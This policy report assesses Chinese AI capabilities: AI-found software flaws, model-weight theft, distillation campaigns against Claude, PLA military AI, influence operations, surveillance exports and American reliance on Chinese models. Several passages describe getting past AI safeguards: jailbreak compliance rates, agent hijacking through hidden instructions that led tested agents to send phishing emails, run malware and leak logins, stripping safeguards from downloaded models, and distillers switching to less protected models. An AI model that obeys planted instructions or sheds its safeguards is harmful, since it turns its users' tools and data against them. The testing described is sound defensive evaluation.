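The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The increase may reflect a better model, more searching, or both, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use to Glasswing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search.

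One of Mythos Preview's hardest tests was curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Its developers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, both of which save human time.

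### Why fixing flaws takes longer than finding them

The figures for the 21 organisations count only the flaws people found. Fixing a flaw takes longer, and defenders gain nothing from finding it until it is fixed. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm each report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Then every user has to install it. AI can speed up the early steps, but a hospital or power company may still have to wait for a convenient time to shut its systems down.

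Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, so a rise in the total doesn't mean an equal rise in attacks. But Epoch AI expects that if models as capable as Mythos Preview became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### The deadline for defenders

Keeping a dangerous model private protects people only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. In hacking, that lag is now six to seven months.

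Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open-weight developers stay six to seven months behind the best closed models, they should publish a model of similar ability in October or November 2026. If they follow the older trend, which Mythos Preview beat by about seven months, they should take until May or June 2027. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would match a jump this large. A bank or a power company should still plan on the earlier date, since preparing too early would do it far less harm than preparing too late.

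Safeguards will not help much after that. Anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its restrictions, and AISI's testers found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely slowed them. The models are also cheap to use. One long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

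Publishing a security fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users are at risk until they receive the fix. In October, Epoch AI used Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers will have to shorten or eliminate the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

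A Chinese company could give its government a new model before releasing it publicly, so Beijing may be able to use it before everyone else, including criminals. Chinese hackers also tend to be among the first to use new tools, according to an Atlantic Council fellow quoted in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026).

Uren (2026) argues that open-weight progress has made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. He was writing in June, just after the cyber agencies of the United States and its four closest intelligence partners had warned organisations to get ready. He is right that restriction can't last, but it can still help, because six months is long enough for the maker of an operating system to repair its worst flaws, provided it doesn't spend the time just collecting more reports.

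### Four ways to take a model

American officials use the word "theft" for several different things, some of which are legal:

| What the rival takes | How | What it gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a model's trained parameters) | A break-in, or an insider who copies them | The complete model | Chips to run it |
| Methods | Stolen code or documents | Knowledge of how to train a similar model | Data, and chips for training |
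| Staff | Job offers, usually legal | Experience, including of what failed | Data, and chips for training |
| Outputs, through distillation | Large numbers of questions to the model | Examples to imitate | A decent model of its own, and chips for training |

Theft of model weights would do the most damage. The thief would get the whole model at once, could remove its safeguards, and would avoid a training run that China doesn't have enough chips for. If an American company had kept the model for internal use, the theft could eliminate a lead that outsiders didn't know existed.

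The public evidence of Chinese theft is much weaker for model weights than for model outputs. The Jerusalem Post ties the Artex case to warnings that leading AI companies remain exposed to foreign spies, but such warnings are about what could happen. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an attempt to reach one of the company's unreleased models, but the attackers were Russian-speaking criminals who wanted to use the model, not copy its weights. They tried more than a dozen routes and struck about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, but failed to reach the model. A successful theft by a skilled intelligence service might never become public, though, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

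### What Anthropic counted

Distillation is the best-documented form of copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

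By September Anthropic had traced campaigns to seven Chinese companies, and the largest was far bigger than anything in the first report:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
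| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| SenseTime | None | No total given |

The September figures cover different periods, so they don't rank the companies exactly. An exchange is also a single question and answer, and some exchanges did more than supply training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the PLA and was asking about surveillance footage, so Moonshot had handed Chinese security data to an American company.

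These are one company's accusations against its competitors. The February post includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind it. Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs.

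The line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice is also somewhat unclear, a question Fortune (2026) raised after the February post. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to secret, large-scale copying without permission, and the use of false identities and stolen credit cards makes that objection easier to accept.

### How much distillation explains

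Anthropic claims that these Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It concludes that their progress doesn't show that chip controls have failed, since the companies are partly borrowing American work and need advanced chips even to do that. Just Security argues that engineering alone doesn't account for China's apparent gains in efficiency. Chan and Brookings consider distillation only part of the explanation.

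The volume of data doesn't show how much these companies gained from it. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 755 billion tokens, or 2% of the 35 trillion on which Meituan trained LongCat 2.0. But developers use this kind of data late in training, to teach a model to reason through hard problems, and a small amount can help a lot at that stage. In its own experiments, Anthropic found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

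A rough comparison between companies suggests that distillation isn't the main cause of Chinese AI progress. Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot between May and July 2026, but Moonshot released China's leading model that summer. If distillation explained most of the progress, Alibaba should probably have been ahead, although Moonshot may have chosen more valuable exchanges. Distillation also works best for catching up, because a student model learns mainly what its teacher can already do.

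The strongest evidence that distillation matters for security involves Zhipu. According to Anthropic, the company ran a distillation campaign aimed at the hacking skills of leading American models before it released GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 then became the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, and it is the model that turned the Firefox fixes into attacks. Nobody has shown how much of its skill came from the copied outputs. If much of it did, distillation has shortened the time defenders have to prepare.

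Zhipu first tried to copy Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged to be less well protected. A careful developer can therefore protect its own model, but others can still copy similar hacking skills from a competitor's less protected model.

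## Assessing China's military use of AI

In a war with the United States, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) would want AI for much more than hacking. It has advertised thousands of contracts for tools to find ships, advise commanders and steer drones. Outsiders know far more about which tools the PLA has requested than about which of them work.

### What the PLA wants AI to do

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation as a progression from machinery to networks and data, and finally to AI, a stage they call "intelligentisation". According to Pentagon analysts quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, China expects the next revolution in warfare to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing.

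China's doctrine for military AI is mostly about information. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA aims to paralyse an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. It wants AI to sort through data from satellites, drones and ships fast enough to find those weak points while they can still be hit.

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for software to help find targets, for example by tracking ships, recognising submarines from sonar data or calculating satellites' orbits. The PLA emphasises submarines because American ones tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones.

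Other requests are for decision-support software, which combines reports from many sources and suggests what to do. Unusually, the PLA wants this software partly because it doubts its own officers' judgment and hopes that machines will compensate. One unit wanted a system to control a swarm of more than 80 drones over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also asked for electronic warfare tools to detect and jam satellite communications.

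There is much less evidence on logistics, partly because the study by Probasco and colleagues focuses on command, intelligence and targeting. According to a congressional report described in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA is interested in using AI to write medical records and support doctors' decisions. Such tools would save staff time, but software can't replace the transport aircraft and overseas bases that the PLA lacks.

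### From a request to a fielded weapon

A request for proposals shows only that someone in the PLA wanted something. Most of the requests in the study had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials. None was for a major weapons system. The collection also leaves out secret programmes, so it could overstate what the PLA uses in some areas and understate it in others.

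There is good evidence that the PLA also buys AI. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 organisations involved in AI-related military procurement. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts. State-owned companies still lead the market. A contract also doesn't show that a combat unit uses the product.

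Evidence from exercises is patchier. State media have published pictures of armed robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree in military drills, according to the Taipei Times (2025), but the pictures don't show how much the dogs did without a human operator. In November 2024 the PLA also sought robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had supplied them.

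The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA displayed aerial and underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets at a parade in September 2025. The display is not evidence that these machines work in combat. There is no reliable public count of fielded systems, and Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell how far the PLA has adopted what it requested.

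### How civilian models reach the PLA

The easiest way for the PLA to get a Chinese AI model is to download it. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights (Luong, 2026, *Two Loops*), so a PLA unit or its contractor can run the models on a closed network without the developer's help or knowledge.

Procurement documents show that the PLA is using AI, or at least wants to. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of them from a six-month period in 2025 that explicitly call for tools based on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe one request for a tool to command a group of unmanned vehicles and another for a tool to translate, analyze flight paths and compare images.

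Some requests also name American chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which US rules bar from sale to China, to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of the larger of these models. The order was also tiny. Sixteen chips fit in two servers and equal about 0.02% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Export controls can slow the training of China's best models, but they will struggle to stop smuggling on such a small scale.

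Chinese military researchers also distil American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation. According to the fuller text carried by MyJoyOnline, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks.

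The PLA may also have direct contact with developers. According to the congressional report, people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

The evidence is strongest that China's military has experimented with civilian models and weakest that it uses them in operations. Military researchers had little reason to make up the methods they described in their papers. The procurement documents are harder to check, because the ones that Probasco and colleagues used have gone offline and Reuters couldn't verify every tender that Jamestown found, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The members of Congress who made the Zhipu allegation also want to restrict Chinese models. The allegation could still be true, but a visit doesn't show that a military version of Zhipu's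 model exists.

### What AI would change in a war over Taiwan

The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. But in March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027", in a passage quoted by Crosscheck.

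The Pentagon lists an invasion, a bombardment and possibly a blockade among China's options. AI would matter least in the opening bombardment of airfields and ports, because these are fixed targets whose locations the PLA already knows. It could matter much more against American ships, because they move.

Suppose that a satellite photographs a ship travelling at 30 knots and that a missile needs 30 minutes to reach it. While PLA staff analyse the picture and approve the strike, the ship keeps moving, and the area in which it could be grows with the square of the delay:

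| Time to analyse and approve | Total delay | Distance the ship could travel | Area where it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 45 nautical miles | 6,400 square nautical miles |
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 nautical miles | 2,800 square nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 nautical miles | 1,300 square nautical miles |
| None | 30 minutes | 15 nautical miles | 700 square nautical miles |

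Cutting the staff work from an hour to ten minutes shrinks the area by a factor of five, which makes it much easier for the missile's own sensor to find the ship. This speedup is probably the most important thing AI could do for the PLA in such a war. It would also address a known weakness. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, expect the PLA to have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", quickly finding and striking targets that nobody planned for in advance.

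However, the last row shows that even instant analysis can't eliminate the problem. The PLA would need to keep watching the ship during the missile's flight, and American forces would try to blind or fool Chinese satellites and drones.

Better targeting also can't make up for a shortage of missiles. If the PLA had 200 suitable missiles and had to fire 20 at a ship to get through its defences, it could hit at most ten ships. Poor targeting that wasted half the missiles would reduce that to five. AI could bring that back up to ten, but the PLA would need more missiles to hit an eleventh ship.

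Finding submarines is a harder problem for AI. It can pick out a faint sound from background noise, but it can't recover a sound that no sensor recorded. Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an Achilles' heel of the Chinese navy. If AI did make American submarines much easier to find, it would remove one of the main threats to an invasion fleet. That would change the war more than faster staff work would, but no public evidence suggests that China has made such a breakthrough.

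Closer to Taiwan, AI could keep drones useful when the defender jams their radio links. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could navigate and help choose targets after losing communications. Taiwan and the United States can use the same method, and it may help them more than it helps China, because an invasion fleet has to cross the strait in large, visible ships that are good targets for cheap autonomous weapons.

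In a blockade, the PLA would have to sort ships heading for Taiwan from ordinary traffic. Many of its requests are for AI that learns normal shipping patterns, which would make unusual ones stand out. The PLA would still need enough ships and aircraft to stop the vessels the software found.

The same is true of an invasion, because software can't carry troops. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) describes how China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, built bridges that let ships unload without a port, and hardened dozens of air bases. These preparations and China's growing missile force would probably affect the outcome more than anything in the AI procurement documents. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* covers a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each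 year on military equipment than the United States does.

The best-known public war game of an invasion supports this emphasis on ships and munitions. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran the game 24 times for the think tank CSIS and published the results in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. American forces used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. The game did not test AI, so its results can't be used to estimate how much those losses would have grown with better Chinese targeting.

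War games also depend on the people who play China. Morris (2026), who has taken part in dozens, recalls in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* repeatedly hearing the question of how Beijing would respond to a particular American move. If experienced players are still asking that, a game is more useful for revealing a shortage of missiles than for predicting who would win.

### Reasons to doubt the PLA

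China hasn't fought a major war since its conflict with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago, and it performed relatively poorly in that one, according to *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026). RAND analyst Timothy Heath adds that armies have repeatedly failed to use advanced weapons well in battle (Egypt Independent).

The lack of combat also deprives the PLA of data. An AI system that recognises ships can learn from peacetime photographs, but one that advises commanders needs examples of how battles unfold. The PLA would have to rely on data from simulations, foreign wars and its own exercises, and its exercise records may be misleading. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, proficiency reports and maintenance records among the possible effects of corruption. Software that learned from such records could recommend sending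 a unit that isn't ready to fight.

The PLA's rigid command structure could waste much of the time that AI saves. A PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who may disagree. If the two take 50 minutes to approve a strike, software that cuts analysis from ten minutes to one shortens the hour-long process by only nine minutes. The PLA might be tempted to remove people from the decision, but its leaders would then have to let a machine make a choice they don't trust their own officers to make.

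China's leaders have added to the confusion by purging many operational commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, and may have replaced them with loyal officers rather than capable ones. Blasko and Gunnell argue in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals* that the PLA's lasting shortcomings may leave China's leaders less confident than they would like to be before starting a major war.

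Treating PLA requests as fielded weapons would repeat a mistake American analysts made about the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, they feared it would build far more long-range bombers than it did, until spy planes found few of them. Fears of a "missile gap" followed. Late in the decade, official estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, but in September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, the intelligence agencies put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The earlier estimates were too high partly because analysts assumed Soviet industry was building as much as it could.

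American intelligence analysts have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than most of them had expected. Shugart thinks sceptics of the PLA now make a similar error by giving its real failings more weight than the forces it has built to overcome them. He argues that nobody can be confident an invasion would fail, though he doesn't claim it would succeed. Erickson (2026) points out in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the Pentagon also found China was still making progress toward its 2027 goals despite the purges.

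The sceptics are most persuasive about complex operations, in which many units must adapt together. Their case is weaker for narrow tasks such as spotting ships in satellite images, because a badly led army can still do those well if the software works and the missiles are ready.

### Whether faster adoption matters more than better models

According to The Cipher Brief, a lead of a few months in AI models gives little advantage in war because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted there, says that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever has the data, connects the software to command systems and is willing to use it.

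The CSET researchers who did the procurement studies also argue that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" but betting on many small gains, in an article summarised in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. Short contracts let the PLA find out cheaply what fails. It can also draw on China's civilian makers of drones, robots and batteries.

However, nobody has shown that the PLA is adopting AI faster. A six-month contract only sets the deadline for delivering a trial product. Turning that product into something soldiers trust takes much longer, and Estes considers this step the Pentagon's biggest obstacle too. Many PLA requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies. American policy now also favours speed, under Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models.

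Lohn (2026), in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, warns that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit unless a country knows how it will turn AI into victory. Measuring how long the PLA takes to go from seeing a ship to firing at it would be more useful to American intelligence agencies than tracking which country has the best model.

### How much of the threat depends on frontier models

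Most of the AI that would matter in a war over Taiwan is small and specialised. A drone or missile has little room for computing hardware, and it can't rely on a distant data centre when the enemy is jamming its link. Even the PLA research that used American models didn't need the best ones. In 2025, PLA researchers were still publishing work based on GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022 and is far weaker than China's current open-weight models.

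| Military use | AI it mainly needs | What limits it most | Value of a better frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking ships | Image recognition and combining sensor data | Satellites, drones and missiles | Low |
| Finding submarines | Sound analysis | Sensors and the submarines' quietness | Low, unless it helps invent a new method |
| Drones without a radio link | Small models on board | Chips, batteries and production | Low |
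| Jamming | Signal recognition | Transmitters and knowledge of enemy signals | Low |
| Planning and advice to commanders | Large language models | Data, trust and command structure | Moderate |
| Hacking | Large language models and agents | Access to networks, and how fast defenders fix flaws | High |

These ratings are judgments about the next few years. A frontier model can help engineers write the software for a small model or generate the examples that train it, so progress at the frontier eventually helps with all these uses. McFaul and Bresnick therefore argue that slowing China's leading developers will also slow the PLA. Their argument is reasonable for planning and hacking, where the PLA relies on commercial language models. It is much less convincing for ship tracking, because the PLA can keep using any model it has already downloaded, and what it still lacks is mostly hardware.

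Even if American companies built AGI first, the PLA would still have its missiles, ferries and software good enough to help find ships. AGI could help the United States design better decoys or defences, but factory bottlenecks would still limit how many it could build. An AGI lead would help most against Chinese hacking and least against a missile attack in the first weeks of a war.

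## Assessing influence campaigns, surveillance exports and reliance on Chinese models

China can also gain influence abroad without cyberattacks or military force. Propagandists can use AI to write convincing posts in English, Chinese companies can sell surveillance systems to other governments, and American companies can build free Chinese models into their products. The harm builds up over years, so it is difficult to measure and can easily be exaggerated.

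### What AI adds to Chinese propaganda

Chinese propaganda aimed at foreigners used to be easy to spot. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, state-backed accounts recycled stock photos and repeated identical lines, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. With AI, one operator can create new images and thousands of differently worded posts at little cost, even in a language they don't speak, and tailor each post to its reader.

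The most detailed evidence concerns GoLaxy, a company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discovered 399 pages of its documents, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). They are now public in the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents*. Goldstein and Benson told Lawfare that GoLaxy's system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates online personas that are hard to expose. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that the company had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

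It is much less clear what GoLaxy has achieved. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese market in which for-profit firms sell censorship, surveillance and propaganda tools, and a firm in that market has good reason to make its product sound powerful. After profiling a senator, it would also have to take several more steps to change a vote. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that earlier campaigns around presidential elections "probably had limited impact" but that "those days are over". They have good evidence that the technology has improved, but not that it is changing many minds.

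OpenAI has seen more ordinary uses. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that China-linked users asked ChatGPT when to post for the most engagement, and asked for code to extract profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. They also had it write a performance review describing their work. Ben Nimmo, who investigated such campaigns for OpenAI, told NPR in 2025 that using AI generally didn't get them more engagement.

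Most Chinese campaigns have struggled to find any audience. Google disabled more than 50,000 YouTube channels belonging to one pro-China network in 2022. It reported that 58% of the channels had no subscribers and 42% of their videos had no views. Using AI to make more videos does not increase a campaign's reach if nobody watches them.

AI propaganda can persuade people who read it. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024) tested articles on more than 8,000 American adults. About 24% of those who read nothing agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47% of those who read real foreign propaganda and 44% of those who read articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. But the researchers gave participants the articles, while a real propagandist has to find readers, and they didn't test whether the effect lasted.

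Low view counts are therefore reassuring about mass campaigns, but not about narrow ones. A fake persona that befriends a congressional aide may do damage even if it reaches nobody else. The counts also include only the campaigns that platforms found, and AI makes the more skillful ones harder to find. Taiwan has more to fear from influence campaigns than the United States does, because Beijing cares more about Taiwan's politics and needs to sway far fewer voters there.

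### Surveillance systems sold abroad

Chinese companies sell cameras, facial recognition software and the control rooms that connect them to police records. The software converts each face into numbers and compares them with those for people on a watch list, so a police force can follow thousands of people without paying thousands of officers to watch screens.

The best-known count, Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019), is now seven years old. It found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Huawei alone supplied at least 50. Feldstein included technology used for legitimate policing as well as abuse, so the figures measure the size of the market, not the amount of repression.

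Economists led by Martin Beraja have tested whether surveillance AI helps governments suppress dissent. *AI-tocracy* (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that unrest then fell in the places that bought more. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of unrest. AI imports from the United States showed no such pattern. Purchases from China also coincided with weaker political institutions, but they may not have caused the weakness, because a government that is already cracking down would probably both buy cameras and undermine its courts. The evidence that surveillance AI reduces protest is therefore stronger for China than for its customers.

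Exported surveillance technology mostly harms people living under the governments that use it. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, groups surveillance with censorship, influence campaigns and espionage as risks that Chinese AI poses to the United States. That grouping makes it easy to treat every exported camera as a threat to Americans. A camera that helps police arrest a Ugandan opposition activist is a human rights problem but does little to weaken American security.

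The clearest danger to Americans is that someone could use a foreign city's cameras to track US diplomats and spies. In 2018 a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel used Mexico City's cameras to follow an FBI official, according to the US Justice Department's inspector general. A Chinese supplier with remote access for maintenance could make such tracking easier for Beijing. But an attacker doesn't need to have supplied the cameras, so American officials abroad need protection from city cameras regardless of who supplied them.

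### How far Chinese models have spread

Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve millions of customers or never be used. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that no central source can track open-weight models, because people can run them on any computer that is powerful enough.

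Popularity also varies greatly from one model to the next. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. But it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek's R1 and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. By those figures, gpt-oss had at least twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

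A few American companies have given Congress better figures. Airbnb uses one version of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

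Beijing is also seeking customers through diplomacy. Asia Times (2026) reported that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. An AI partnership can range from a training course to a national data centre, so the number alone doesn't show how many of these countries will rely on Chinese models.

### How costly it would be to leave

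The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The committees cite good evidence of China's intent: a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports that create lasting dependence.

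The comparison is weaker on cost. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything. Replacing a model also requires no physical work on towers, though a model can be harder to find than tower equipment, as the Cursor case shows.

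Beijing can't switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, but it can withhold the next one. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. On Raschka's figures, a company that had to switch to the best American open-weight model would lose about three months of progress, and might also pay more. That would inconvenience Airbnb but give Beijing little control over it. A poorer country that had built its public services around Chinese models, chips and cloud companies would find it much harder to switch.

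Chinese developers are also starting to charge for models that look free. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first. This could make an American cloud company Moonshot's business partner on terms its customers might never see.

### What testers found

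CAISI has tested several Chinese models for two common weaknesses. One is vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The other is vulnerability to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. When CAISI hijacked DeepSeek agents in a simulated workplace, the agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

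TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports CAISI's figures on how often models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. Anthropic ran its own test on biological weapons, which its co-founder Jack Clark described to Congress in *Questions for the Record* (2025). CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results within a week of the model's release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

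| Chinese model | Test | Its result | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Openly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | Complied with 94% | Complied with 8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Agent hijacking | 12 times more likely to obey the attacker | Baseline |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 24 questions about biological weapons | Refused 4 | Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Misleading Party narratives | 5% of answers in English, 12% in Chinese | 2 to 3% |
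| Kimi K3 | 32-step attack on a simulated company | Reached step 17 on average | The best reached step 28.5 on average |

The DeepSeek results date from 2025, and Chinese models have improved since. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests even when CAISI used a jailbreak. However, it never refused to write exploits when CAISI gave it a working agent's tools and didn't state a malicious purpose.

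These comparisons also favour American models somewhat. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested American models with their developers' extra filters switched on. That is the right comparison for a customer choosing between them, but it doesn't show that the American models themselves behave better.

The Claude models also failed to refuse about half of the biology questions. Clark told Congress that DeepSeek's R1 models were not capable enough to create materially new national security risks. Newer models are much more capable, so their safeguards matter more.

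The evidence on political slant is mixed. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who favours restrictions, writes in Just Security that the slant grows with every new Chinese model, in every language. CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't fit that claim. The model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table because CAISI used a broader set of questions than in its first DeepSeek tests.

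Newer results may not be available. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such findings.

### Which risks disappear on the user's own machines

Someone who uses DeepSeek's own app sends every question to a Chinese company. Someone who downloads the model and runs it on an American server doesn't, which removes the risk that most worries companies with customer data. Other risks come from the model itself, so they remain wherever it runs:

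| Risk | Through the Chinese developer's service | On the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees user data | Yes | No |
| The developer changes or withdraws the model | Yes | No, though it can withhold later versions |
| Political slant | Yes | Yes, unless the user retrains the model |
| Hidden behaviour or insecure code | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders hijack an agent | Yes | Yes |
| The user removes the safeguards | Difficult | Easy |

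An agent running on an American server can still leak data if an outsider hijacks it. The company can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent can open and whom it can contact, as it should with any model.

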